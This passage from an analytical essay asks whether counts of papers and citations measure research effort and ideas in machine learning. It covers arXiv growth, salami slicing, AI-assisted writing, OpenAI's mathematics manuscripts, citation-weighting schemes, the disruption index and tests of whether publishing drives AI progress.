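The total number of papers is less informative than papers per head, because it also rises when more people join a field. But a sudden acceleration could mean that papers had become easier to write. The economist Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham looked for such an acceleration in *The number of economics papers is not exploding on arXiv*. In arXiv's machine learning category, the number of new papers grew by 18% a year both from 2022 to 2024 and from 2024 to 2026. Between the same two periods, annual growth rose from 14% to 19% in economics and from 9% to 14% in statistics.

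ChatGPT was already available for most of the first period. If it raised the number of machine learning papers by a similar percentage every year, growth would have been higher in both periods, and comparing the two would not reveal its effect.

Goldsmith-Pinkham warns that analysts can easily create a false surge by sorting arXiv papers by the date of their last update. Suppose researchers in a field post 1,000 new papers every year, and in 2026 they also revise 200 papers from 2024. Sorting by last update gives 800 papers for 2024 and 1,200 for 2026, so a field with no growth appears to have grown by 50% in two years. Analysts should use the date of the first version.

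Figures from later in 2026 suggest that arXiv submissions did surge. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, a post on arXiv's blog, reports 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions grew by 40% a year over that period, compared with just under 10% a year between September 2016 and September 2024. Boboris also describes a sharp increase in submissions per author and says AI tools are helping to cause it.

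This doesn't contradict the steady 18% for machine learning, because the September figures cover every subject and Goldsmith-Pinkham's data end several months earlier. Submissions also include papers that arXiv's moderators later reject. But an analyst can no longer assume that papers per head are flat just because they were flat in Brand's data.

From 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so large teams can avoid it by taking turns to submit. The limit did not reduce the total number of submissions in its first month. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports 42,000 new papers in October.

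The limit could still affect paper counts in later years. Someone who would have posted four short papers in a month may combine them into two longer ones. The work per paper would then double because arXiv changed its rules, and an analyst who measured effort by the count would think research had slowed down.

### Salami slicing

Researchers can also publish more papers from the same research by splitting it up, which is called salami slicing. In the extreme case, they divide a dataset into the smallest pieces that a journal will accept.

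To detect slicing directly, someone has to compare papers by the same people and decide whether the papers' data and methods overlap so much that one paper would have been enough. This requires judgement, because a long project can produce several results that deserve separate papers.

Fanelli and Larivière tested indirectly whether researchers were splitting their work into smaller papers. If so, each researcher should have been publishing more papers, after adjusting for co-authors. They found no such increase and concluded that fears of widespread splitting are probably wrong or at least exaggerated.

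The test can detect an increase in slicing but not how common slicing is. If researchers had split every project in two throughout the century, their publication rate would have been just as flat. The test could also miss an increase if researchers had less time for research. Someone who publishes as many papers as a predecessor in half the research hours puts half as much work into each one.

Neither Fanelli and Larivière nor Brand measured slicing in machine learning. One could start by using the code links that Brand collected to find pairs of papers by overlapping teams that link to the same code. Each pair may come from one project, and someone could read a sample from different years to check.

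The effect of slicing one study into several papers depends on what the analyst wants the count to measure. Suppose two fields each complete 300 studies a year, but the first publishes 1.2 papers per study and the second 1.8, for totals of 360 and 540 papers. An analyst who treats papers as ideas would conclude that the second field had 50% more ideas, although both fields completed the same number of studies.

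Slicing doesn't distort estimates of a field's growth in effort if the average number of papers per study stays the same. A field that grows from 300 studies to 1,200 in ten years, at 1.2 papers per study, goes from 360 papers to 1,440, so both counts grow fourfold. If slicing increases from 1.2 to 1.8 papers per study over the same decade, the field ends with 2,160 papers, and the paper count grows sixfold. Paper counts then overstate the growth of output for the same reason.

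That increase is a drift of about 0.04 a year. Slicing alone is unlikely to cause a drift as large as 0.20 a year for a decade, because the average study would have to yield more than seven times as many papers at the end as at the beginning.

Funders can change how finely researchers slice their results into papers by changing what they reward. Fanelli and Larivière mention that the German Research Foundation limited how many papers applicants could list on their CVs, and that the Netherlands stopped using the total number of publications in its national research assessment. If such rules make researchers combine their results into fewer papers, the number of papers will grow more slowly than the amount of research.

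### Papers written with AI tools

Language models can shorten the time it takes to write a paper without changing the research in it. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) gives the most detailed estimate of the models' effect on the number of papers. It uses 2.1 million papers posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law).

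The method has four steps.

1. They measured how often each word appears in abstracts from before 2023, when almost nobody was using ChatGPT to write papers.
2. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite those abstracts and measured the word frequencies again.
3. They compared later abstracts with both sets of frequencies. An author's first paper whose abstract looked sufficiently like AI writing marked the point at which that author had adopted a language model.
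4. They compared how many papers these authors submitted before and after that point with the numbers for similar authors who showed no sign of using AI.

Adoption was associated with 36.2% more papers on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN. The increase was largest for authors less likely to be native English speakers. For authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, it was 43.0% on arXiv and almost 90% on bioRxiv and SSRN. For authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, it ranged from 23.7% on arXiv to 46.2% on SSRN.

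People writing in a second language benefit more from the tools, which suggests that the tools save time mainly on writing. This difference would be harder to explain if the tools mostly helped with ideas or data analysis.

The percentages may overstate the effect of the tools. Kusumegi and colleagues say their study can't establish cause and effect, because people choose when to start using AI. A researcher with three projects to finish has more reason to seek help with writing, and would have submitted more papers anyway. The method also identifies adopters by their papers, so authors must submit at least one to count, and those who submit many have more chances to trigger the detector. Larger teams could also explain part of the increase if each co-author gets full credit for a paper.

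But Kusumegi and colleagues' data end in June 2024, before companies released models that can carry out long research tasks. The researchers expect later tools to have much larger effects. They also excluded the main AI subjects so that the boom in AI research would not distort their results. Their figures therefore can't be applied directly to machine learning.

The study's one test on machine learning papers concerns quality. It used 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading conference, and about 28,000 reviews of them. More complex language went with higher reviewer scores in papers written without AI help, but with lower scores in papers written with it. Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that polished AI writing often hides weak research. If so, counting the additional papers overstates the number of new ideas as well as the amount of work.

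The effect on a whole field also depends on how many of its researchers use the tools. Liang et al. (2025) estimated that language models had modified up to 22% of computer science papers by September 2024, compared with at most 9% in mathematics. Suppose that 22% of a field's papers come from authors who write 36.2% more because of AI. Without it, those authors would have written about 16 papers for every 22, and the field would have produced about 94 papers instead of 100. AI would therefore have raised the total by about 6% over almost two years, which would be hard to see in a field growing by 18% a year.

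If everyone in the field adopted the tools over four years and wrote 36.2% more as a result, the drift would be about 0.08 a year. A field growing by 18% a year has a continuous growth rate of 0.166, so writing tools would account for almost half of its apparent growth. The drift would stop once everyone had adopted them, unless the tools kept improving.

AI may speed up the early stages of research far more than it increases the number of finished papers. Brand compares research with software development, where Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimate that AI raised the amount of code written more than tenfold but had a much smaller effect on the number of releases. If research follows the same pattern, a count of finished papers would be less distorted than a count of drafts. Brand suspects that researchers' attention is now a bottleneck, because they still have to understand what the AI has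 produced before they publish it.

### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The manuscripts required hardly any human writing. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

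*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports full solutions to 63% of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Of the 372 results, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. An AI-made ranking of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics includes 90 of the problems the model worked on successfully.

Even here, the number of papers is a poor guide to the number of ideas. The same research could be counted as 372 results or 722 papers, almost two papers for each problem, and some papers rely on others in the collection. Retraction Watch reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because one sign error had spoiled an argument in one and a construction that the other two needed. The results also vary in size, since some settle a famous question and others cover only a special case.

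The count overstates human effort by a much larger factor. At two researcher-years per paper, as in the example of 50 papers by 100 authors, 722 papers would stand for 1,444 researcher-years. People at OpenAI still had to choose problems and prepare the release, but most results took one prompt, so they can't have spent anywhere near that long. A count of unique authors errs in the other direction, because the model's work adds hardly anyone to that count.

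### Whether computing power should count as effort

To be consistent, an analyst who counts the 372 results should also count the computing power used to produce them. An AI model that finds proofs is doing research, and running it costs money. In the models of automated research described earlier, AI systems already count towards the research input I. If the analyst counted only the hours people spent on the results, mathematical research would appear to have suddenly become far more productive, when the company had in fact replaced one input, mathematicians' time, with another, computing power.

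Failed attempts should count as well. Leech and colleagues say that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so it failed to make progress on more than 90% of them. If each attempt took three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, the attempts took 12,000 hours in total, or about 32 hours for each problem on which the model made progress. Paper counts leave out people's failures too, but the error cancels out if the failure rate stays constant. AI's failure rate may change quickly as models improve or as companies give them harder problems.

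The harder question is which unit to use for the computing power.

- **Running time.** An analyst could count the hours that the model runs. But an hour from a better model may achieve more than a hundred hours from a worse one, so a total in hours would mix very different amounts of research.
- **Human equivalents.** An analyst could ask how long mathematicians would have needed to get the same results. This makes the answer circular. If effort means whatever time people would have needed for the output, research productivity can never rise, however good the model becomes.
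- **Cost.** An analyst could divide spending on computing power by the cost of employing a researcher, much as Bloom and colleagues divided research spending by wages.

Cost is the most practical of these, because companies know what they spend. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the computing power for each result costs $100 to $1,000. If all 4,000 attempts cost that much, the total is $400,000 to $4 million. Assuming a researcher costs $200,000 a year, that would pay for 2 to 20 researcher-years. Using the paper count to measure effort would therefore overstate it by a factor of about 70 to 700.

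This calculation leaves out the cost of developing the model, which also serves many other purposes, and any results that took more computing power than usual. OpenAI says one such result, a 199-page paper on the Riemann zeta function, did not come from its standard procedure. Prices also may not reflect the true cost. Brand thinks a $200 monthly subscription to OpenAI's coding tool gave access to computing power that would have cost more than $1,000 at the company's usual rates. If companies subsidise AI use heavily in some years and not in others, spending will be a misleading measure of how research input is growing.

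The work behind a paper is easier to estimate in mathematics than in machine learning, because most proofs need no experiments. If AI systems wrote 722 machine learning papers, an analyst would have to count the computing power used to test the ideas as well as the computing power used to come up with them.

A count of arXiv papers for October 2026 would also miss OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts, because OpenAI put them on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The count would include papers that mathematicians posted on arXiv to build on the new results.

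## Whether weighting papers by citations repairs the count

Papers differ in how much work and how many ideas they contain, so an analyst may want some to count for more than others. The usual way is to weight each paper by its citations, the number of later papers that list it as a reference.

A small share of machine learning papers gets a large share of the citations. Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, followed 1,527 papers submitted in 2023 to ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Over 16 months the papers received an average of 14.7 citations each, but the median was 4, and one paper received 979. The 22 papers with more than 150 citations made up 1.4% of the papers and received at least 18% of the citations.

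If most useful ideas come from a small group of influential papers, a count of those papers should follow the growth of ideas more closely than a count of all papers. Citation weights might also improve a measure of effort, because a paper that took a weekend probably attracts fewer citations than one that took a skilled team a year. But estimating r requires a count that grows at the same rate as the ideas or effort it measures, and the count's growth rate depends heavily on how citations are weighted.

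### What each weighting scheme does over time

Suppose a field publishes 10,000 papers with 30 references each in one year, and 40,000 papers with 50 references each ten years later. For simplicity, assume all references are to papers from the same field and year. An analyst could use any of five measures.

- The total number of citations rises from 300,000 to 2 million, or 6.7-fold.
- The number of papers above a fixed threshold, say 100 citations, can rise even faster. The average paper now receives 50 citations instead of 30, so a paper that would once have received 60 now receives 100. If 2% of the early papers reached 100 citations and 4% reached 60, the number above the threshold rises from 200 to 1,600, or 8-fold.
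- The number of papers in the top 1% of their year rises from 100 to 400. It always grows exactly as fast as the number of papers.
- Normalised citations are a paper's citations divided by the average for its field and year. The average weight is therefore always 1, and the weights add up to the number of papers, which rises 4-fold.
- The number of papers in the top 100 doesn't rise at all.

The assumption about the threshold is realistic. Among the papers that researchers in the ICML study ranked as their best, 4.2% received more than 100 citations and 16.8% received more than 35. Lowering the threshold by 40% twice, from 100 to 36, therefore means that about four times as many papers exceed it.

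The table shows how each measure affects the growth-ratio estimate of r. When the measure is the output, the input is the number of authors, which grows 4-fold. When the measure is the input, the output is software efficiency, which grows 16-fold.

| Measure | First year | Ten years later | Growth | r, measure as output | r, measure as input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 10,000 | 40,000 | 4-fold | 1.00 | 2.00 |
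| Total citations | 300,000 | 2,000,000 | 6.7-fold | 1.37 | 1.46 |
| Papers with at least 100 citations | 200 | 1,600 | 8-fold | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| Top 1% of the year | 100 | 400 | 4-fold | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Sum of normalised citations | 10,000 | 40,000 | 4-fold | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Top 100 papers | 100 | 100 | None | 0 | Infinite |

The example contains no information about how good the papers are. Every number in the table could be the same even if each later paper contained twice as many ideas as an early one. If an analyst uses these weights to measure the rate of new ideas, the answer will depend largely on the choice of weighting scheme.

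A group of top papers of fixed size can't grow, but an analyst can measure how often new papers enter it. Clancy, in *Science is getting harder*, reports that Chu and Evans (2021) did this. In fields that published more papers, they found that a new paper was less likely ever to reach the top 0.1% by citations, and that the 50 most-cited papers changed less from year to year. This may mean that big discoveries have become rarer. But Clancy also points out that older papers have had longer to collect citations, and that researchers in a large field may keep citing a few standard works to explain where their own work fits in.

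### Longer reference lists

Reference lists in machine learning have grown even more than in the example, though over a longer period. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, found that the average NeurIPS paper had about 11 references in 1987 and 61 in 2022. The average fell to 55 by 2024, and they don't know why. Harrison also found longer lists in AI journals and on arXiv.

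Between 1987 and 2024, the number of NeurIPS papers grew about 50-fold and the number of references in them grew about 250-fold. References per paper therefore grew about fivefold, at an average rate of about 0.04 a year. If total citations grew in line with these references, their growth rate would exceed that of the paper count by about 0.04 a year, which is as much drift as the increase in salami slicing caused in the earlier example.

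*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) reports that, in science as a whole, the number of papers has grown by about 3.3% a year and references per paper by 1.8%. The median paper received 2 citations within five years in the 1980s and 9 in the 2000s. A threshold of nine citations would therefore have selected unusually influential papers in the 1980s but about half of all papers in the 2000s.

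Researchers cite more partly because there is more to cite. *A model for reference list length of scholarly articles* (2023) attributes the growth of reference lists to the growth in the number of articles. Conference rules also affect how many references a paper includes. *Forgotten Knowledge* (2023), a study of language research, describes how the field's main conferences relaxed a strict eight-page limit, first allowing one or two extra pages for references and later an unlimited number. Relaxing a page limit can therefore raise a citation-weighted count.

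Steady growth in the number of papers does not by itself raise citations per paper. *Differences in Impact Factor Across Fields and Over Time* (2008) explains that under steady growth, later papers outnumber the earlier ones they cite by a constant ratio. If growth speeds up, this ratio rises and each paper receives more citations, even if its quality and the length of reference lists stay the same.

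*The Memory of Science* (2016) compares the growing supply of citations to monetary inflation, which suggests correcting for it as economists correct for rising prices. In the worked example, citations per paper rise from 30 to 50, or 1.67-fold. Dividing the 6.7-fold rise in total citations by 1.67 gives 4, which is the growth in the number of papers, so the correction also removes everything the weights added to the plain count.

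### The delay before citations arrive

Recent papers have few citations because other researchers have had little time to cite them. In the ICML study, citations accumulated at a roughly steady rate over the 16 months. At such a rate, a paper that is one year old has half as many citations as an equally good paper that is two years old. If a field published 18% more papers in the second year, those papers would still have 41% fewer citations in total than the first year's, and research would appear to have fallen sharply.

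Analysts usually deal with this by counting only the citations each paper receives in a fixed period, such as its first two years. The series must then end two years before the present, which is a serious loss in a field whose software efficiency may have doubled twice in that time.

Counting citations over a fixed period can also create false growth if researchers start citing new work sooner. Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, examined the references of about 300,000 arXiv papers. In AI papers, the average age of the references fell from more than 12 years in 2013 to less than 7 in 2022, while it hardly changed in the rest of computer science. If papers now receive more of their eventual citations in the first two years, a two-year count rises even when their long-term influence does not.

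### Whether citations follow quality

Citations would still be useful for comparing papers of the same age if better papers received more of them. Studies that compare citations with expert opinion have found anything from almost no relationship to a fairly strong one.

Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research*, compared reviewers' scores with the logarithm of citations per month. The correlation was 0.15 for accepted ICLR papers, so scores accounted for only about 2% of the variation in citations. At NeurIPS it was about 0.09 to 0.10. Leaving out rejected papers probably lowered these figures, because accepted papers have similar scores. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) reports a much higher correlation of about 0.56 at ICLR 2025, but from only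 126 papers.

A weak correlation between citations and review scores may be due to inconsistent reviewing. Su and colleagues cite a NeurIPS 2021 experiment suggesting that a second group of reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Even a perfect measure of quality would correlate weakly with such scores.

Before the ICML reviews, Su and colleagues asked researchers who had submitted several papers to rank them by quality and significance, and 1,342 did. Papers that their authors ranked first later received an average of 20 citations, twice as many as those ranked last. The difference remained after Su and colleagues allowed for self-citations and for how early each paper appeared online. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had been ranked first by at least one of their authors.

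This is the best evidence here that citations reflect something about a paper's quality, because each author was comparing papers they knew well. But authors may also be good at predicting which topics will be popular. Hoepner and colleagues warn that work in a fashionable field can attract citations regardless of its quality, and conclude that neither citations nor review scores are a definitive measure.

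Papers can also attract citations for reasons other than new ideas. Rangarajan and Krishnan found that the most-cited tenth of NeurIPS papers had slightly more readable abstracts than the least-cited tenth. Besiroglu and colleagues mention a study by Bianchini and colleagues (2020), which found that scientific papers using deep learning tended to receive more citations but combined earlier work in less novel ways. If that pattern holds within machine learning, weighting papers by citations would favour popular methods over unusual ones.

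The most relevant test for models of AI progress would be whether later systems use a paper's ideas. Patents offer a rough version of this test, since inventors have less reason than academics to cite work just to please colleagues. Clancy found that around 2000, US patents citing academic research cited about four papers from the previous five years, but by 2015 they cited fewer than 3.5. This suggests that recent science had become less useful to inventors, even as the number of papers grew. The figures cover all of science, end before most of the recent progress in AI, and leave out unpatented software.

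### Whether new papers replace old ones

Some researchers try to measure ideas by whether a paper makes earlier work obsolete. The best-known measure is the disruption index, also called the CD index. It divides later papers into those that cite the paper but none of its references (x), those that cite both the paper and at least one of its references (y), and those that cite its references but not the paper itself (z). The index is

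D = (x − y) / (x + y + z)

D runs from −1 to 1. A high value means that later researchers cite the new paper but not the work it built on. If x is 6, y is 4 and z is 90, D is 2/100, or 0.02.

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that the average index for papers and patents had fallen for decades. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, attributed the decline to missing data. If a database lists no references for a paper, y and z are both zero and any citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Missing references are more common among older papers. Holst and colleagues checked the original PDFs of 100 papers listed without references and found that 93 did have them. When they removed papers with a score of 1, the decline almost disappeared.

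Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the critics' database was worse than their own. It included millions of editorials, books and other works that were not research articles. Of the 100 papers the critics had checked, 48 were also in Web of Science, the data source for the 2023 study, and 45 of those had their references correctly recorded there. Using the critics' statistical model, Park and colleagues still found that disruptiveness fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, close to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

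*Nature* published both sides on 12 August 2026, according to INSEAD, the business school where Park works. The critics' article appeared under a milder title than before, in which errors in the data "can partially drive" the decline. But VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, still maintains that correcting the errors removes almost all of the decline. Vincent Ginis, who led the critics' research, adds that this doesn't show science is becoming more groundbreaking.

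Longer reference lists also lower the index, so cleaner data would not settle the dispute. In the example above, a longer list might raise z from 90 to 290, since more papers would cite at least one of the references. D would then fall from 0.02 to 0.007, although the paper's contribution was the same. When Petersen and colleagues allowed for such changes, they found that disruptiveness rose slightly between 2005 and 2015. Park and colleagues still find a decline with a version of the index that leaves out z. Petersen and colleagues object that this version is also biased, because y rises when researchers cite more of their own earlier work.

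Even supporters of the disruption index disagree about what it measures. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, argue that it mainly shows whether a paper displaces its own most-cited reference. For the median paper they studied, that reference had 119 times as many citations as the paper itself, so the index was bound to be close to zero. They also report that the index agreed well with the judgments of 20 scholars, who nominated disruptive papers and papers that extended earlier work. But the survey was small, and scholars tend to nominate famous papers. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, entirely reject the index as a measure of innovation.

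The index works especially badly on machine learning conferences. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, studied 36,113 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025, using only citations between them. The index covered 35% of the papers, and most scores were close to 0 or 1. Huang also used a newer measure that compares a paper's position among the works it built on with its position among the works that followed. The yearly average of this measure stayed roughly flat, but Park and colleagues cite studies that found rising disruptiveness in AI.

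Weighting papers by citations wouldn't make the count more informative if the average weight per paper stayed the same. ICLR submissions rose from 489 to 11,663 over the period, or about 24-fold, and the weighted total would rise by the same factor.

### Ideas and effort need different weights

Citation weights are meant to measure the value of what researchers found, so they make more sense for research output than for effort. Suppose two teams of five people each spend a year on a paper, and one paper receives 500 citations while the other receives 5. An analyst who uses citation-weighted papers to measure effort would conclude that the first team did 100 times as much work.

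Using citation-weighted paper counts to measure effort can hide changes in research productivity. If researchers find better ideas in the same number of hours, their papers may attract more citations, and an analyst would record the improvement as extra effort. A measure of effort needs a weight for time or skill that doesn't depend on how well the project turned out.

Besiroglu and colleagues tried to estimate researchers' skill from their records before each paper. They trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning publications to predict later citations and the rank of the journal or conference. They designed the network to reduce all the information it used about a paper's authors to a single number, which became the estimate of the team's skill. On papers not used in training, this number explained more than 55% of the variation in the outcomes, four to five times as much as common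 measures such as authors' earlier citations. The estimate also worked for junior researchers, who usually have few citations.

The estimate still depends on citations, because the network learned to estimate skill by predicting them. Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how citations relate to scientific merit, and that skill has no natural unit. The estimates can therefore help rank teams, but a total that doubles over ten years would not show that the field had twice as much skill. The estimates also don't measure the hours each team worked.

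### Comparisons within one year

Defenders of citation weights can reply that normalised weights are useful for comparing groups in the same year, even though they can't show how fast a field is growing. If two labs each publish 100 papers in 2024, and one has five papers in the top 1% while the other has none, the first lab probably had more influence. Longer reference lists and citation delays affect both labs in much the same way. In their study of readability, Rangarajan and Krishnan compared papers by citation rank within each year.

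The reply is sound if the labs work on similar subjects, or if the analyst also adjusts for field. An analyst could even study returns to research, in a limited way, by comparing the staff and computing power of many labs with the number of influential papers each produced in one year. Because all the labs would be building on roughly the same existing knowledge, differences between them would mostly reflect how much research they did and how well they did it.

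But two labs that pursue the same idea may each publish an influential paper, so the comparison can miss some of the crowding that λ measures for the whole field. The comparison also can't be used to estimate β, which describes how research gets harder as the technology improves. To estimate β or r, the analyst has to compare different years, using a measure of ideas whose growth doesn't come from the length of reference lists or the definition of the top 1%.

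## Whether more papers go with faster gains in AI capability

If paper counts measure effort or ideas, AI should improve faster when researchers publish more. Besiroglu found that the number of authors rose without faster progress on benchmarks, but this doesn't refute the prediction, because the field may have needed the extra authors just to maintain its pace. A fair test compares versions of the Jones law with and without an effect of research input.

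### Testing whether research input has any effect

This is the λ = 0 test that Erdil and colleagues expect any serious input measure to pass. Setting λ to 0 removes research input from the equation, so the growth rate depends only on how far the technology has already advanced. The analyst fits both this restricted version and the full version to the data. The full version always fits at least as well, because it has one more parameter to adjust. A likelihood ratio test gives p, the probability of an improvement in fit at least as large as the one observed if the input had no effect. By convention, a result counts as significant if p is below 0.05.

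In the US productivity data, the estimated effect of Bloom and colleagues' measure of research effort is not statistically significant. The best estimate of λ is 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82 and a p-value of 0.13. λ was negative in 6 of 100 bootstrap runs, which repeat the estimate on artificially varied data. A negative λ would mean that more research slows progress. Erdil and colleagues conclude that the data are only weak evidence that this input affects productivity at all.

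The result doesn't mean that research was useless, because input and productivity rarely moved separately in this record. Their correlation is 0.974. A correlation of ρ reduces the information available for estimating λ and β separately by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), which here is almost 20. This reduction gives the earlier figure of about three independent observations.

Stockfish, an open-source chess program, passes the test, with a p-value of 0.004 from 255 observations of efficiency. Erdil and colleagues measured output by the program's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, and counted each gain of about 99 points as a doubling of efficiency. They measured input by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the main platform for testing changes to the program.

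Erdil and colleagues estimate λ for Stockfish at 0.39, so doubling the number of tests raises the growth rate of efficiency by about 31%. They then fitted both versions to the first 80% of the data and used them to predict the rest. The later data were about 16 times as probable under the version with research input as under the version without it. They call this only a slight advantage and accept that a different model could overturn the finding.

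The estimate of r for Stockfish is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so a true value of 1 is plausible. The growth-ratio estimate is much higher, at 2.4, because efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%. If r is 0.83, 23% annual growth in testing can sustain only about 19% annual growth in efficiency in the long run. Stockfish was therefore improving much faster than it could continue to, and the growth ratio is too high because it is calculated as if that pace were permanent.

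The successful input measure counts experiments rather than papers or people. Chess is also unusually convenient to study, because the tests and the program's strength have precise dates and the tests relate directly to the program.

### Why two smooth trends cannot show an effect

Suppose the efficiency of a technology doubles every year, while the number of papers about it doubles every two years. The Jones law fits this record exactly with λ = 1 and β = 0.5. Each year the extra papers would raise the growth rate by 41%, but ideas also become harder to find, which cancels out the increase.

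The law fits the data equally well for any values in which λ is twice β. These include λ = 2 and β = 1, but also λ = 0 and β = 0, in which case efficiency doubles every year however much researchers publish. The ratio r = λ/β is undefined when both parameters are zero, so the analyst can conclude that r is 2 only by assuming that papers have some effect. To test that assumption, the analyst needs to see whether progress sped up or stalled when publishing did, which more years of the same smooth growth wouldn't show.

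The AI estimates based on counts of papers or authors use even less data, because each relies on a single output figure, an average. A model in which progress happens regardless of these counts can match that average exactly, so the average can't be used to test whether the input matters.

The Bayesian method behind these estimates also allows only positive values of λ, so it assumes that the input has an effect. Even a narrow interval for r is therefore no evidence that the number of papers or authors influenced progress.

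### Publications and measured progress

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, the number of AI papers grew steadily from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024, an average of 8.8% a year. In 2024 it grew 6.3%. The count covers English-language computer science publications that OpenAlex lists and that a program classifies as AI research.

The same survey uses Epoch AI's list of notable models, which contains 119 models from 2023, 98 from 2024 and 95 from 2025. Epoch AI chooses them by hand for advancing the state of the art, for historical importance or for being highly cited. In 2024, the number of papers rose while the number of notable models fell by 18%. This doesn't mean that capability grew more slowly, because a count of models gives a small advance the same weight as a large one. Epoch AI also keeps adding older models, so the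 recent totals may rise.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a better measure of how capable the leading systems are. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes its method, which jointly estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability. The method doesn't assume that ability rises with time or computing power, so any upward trend comes from the benchmark scores.

Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record on the index between December 2021 and December 2025. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and the change could have happened between March 2023 and August 2024. The faster pace seems to have continued. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives a score of 166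 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

The acceleration may not extend to every kind of task. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined. Those three focus on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and reasoning models improved on them two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, which gives a model five attempts to solve unusual machine learning problems, showed no acceleration.

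Paper counts show no comparable jump. Goldsmith-Pinkham found that the number of papers in arXiv's machine learning category grew 18% a year both before and after 2024. At that rate, each two-year period has about 39% more papers than the one before. If a point on the index always stands for the same percentage gain, then even with β at zero, the extra papers alone could explain the faster pace only if λ were about 1.9. With the 8.8% growth in the AI Index, λ would have to be more than 3.5. Epoch AI instead links the acceleration to reasoning models, which are trained with more reinforcement learning and use more computing power to answer questions.

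Estimates of software efficiency growth vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that roughly agree, with the computing power needed for a given performance halving every 6 to 8 months. But MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025, including improvements made after the main training run. Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold.

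Dividing any of these by the growth of the AI Index paper count gives implausibly high values of r. If efficiency triples every year, r is about 13, which would mean that doubling the number of AI papers eventually makes software about 8,000 times as efficient. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, r is 27. The total number of AI papers grew only about a seventh as fast as the number of computer vision authors in the earlier example, partly because the total includes much research outside the fastest-growing areas. Explaining the gains by research effort would require a narrower count or another input that grew much faster.

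### How few ideas account for the gains

A study led by Ho estimated that training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) later investigated which ideas were responsible.

The first experiments were ablations, in which a researcher removes or replaces one component of a system and measures how much more computing power the system then needs to reach the same performance. The test system was a small Transformer. Most of the newer components tested each made it less than twice as efficient. All the changes together, including the Transformer design itself, made it 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network many language models used before Transformers. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even with further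 improvements from other studies, the total gain for small models stayed below 100-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes, the largest with about 29 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The Transformer's advantage grew with computing power. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The newer Transformer components helped by about the same factor at every size.

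The table shows their results from extending these trends to 2023 training runs. The shares are calculated from logarithms because the gains multiply together.

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes in the calculation | 2.6-fold | 12% |
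| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. Those gains fall short of Ho's 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of 6.5, a gap they think could come from better data, smaller innovations or errors in their trends.

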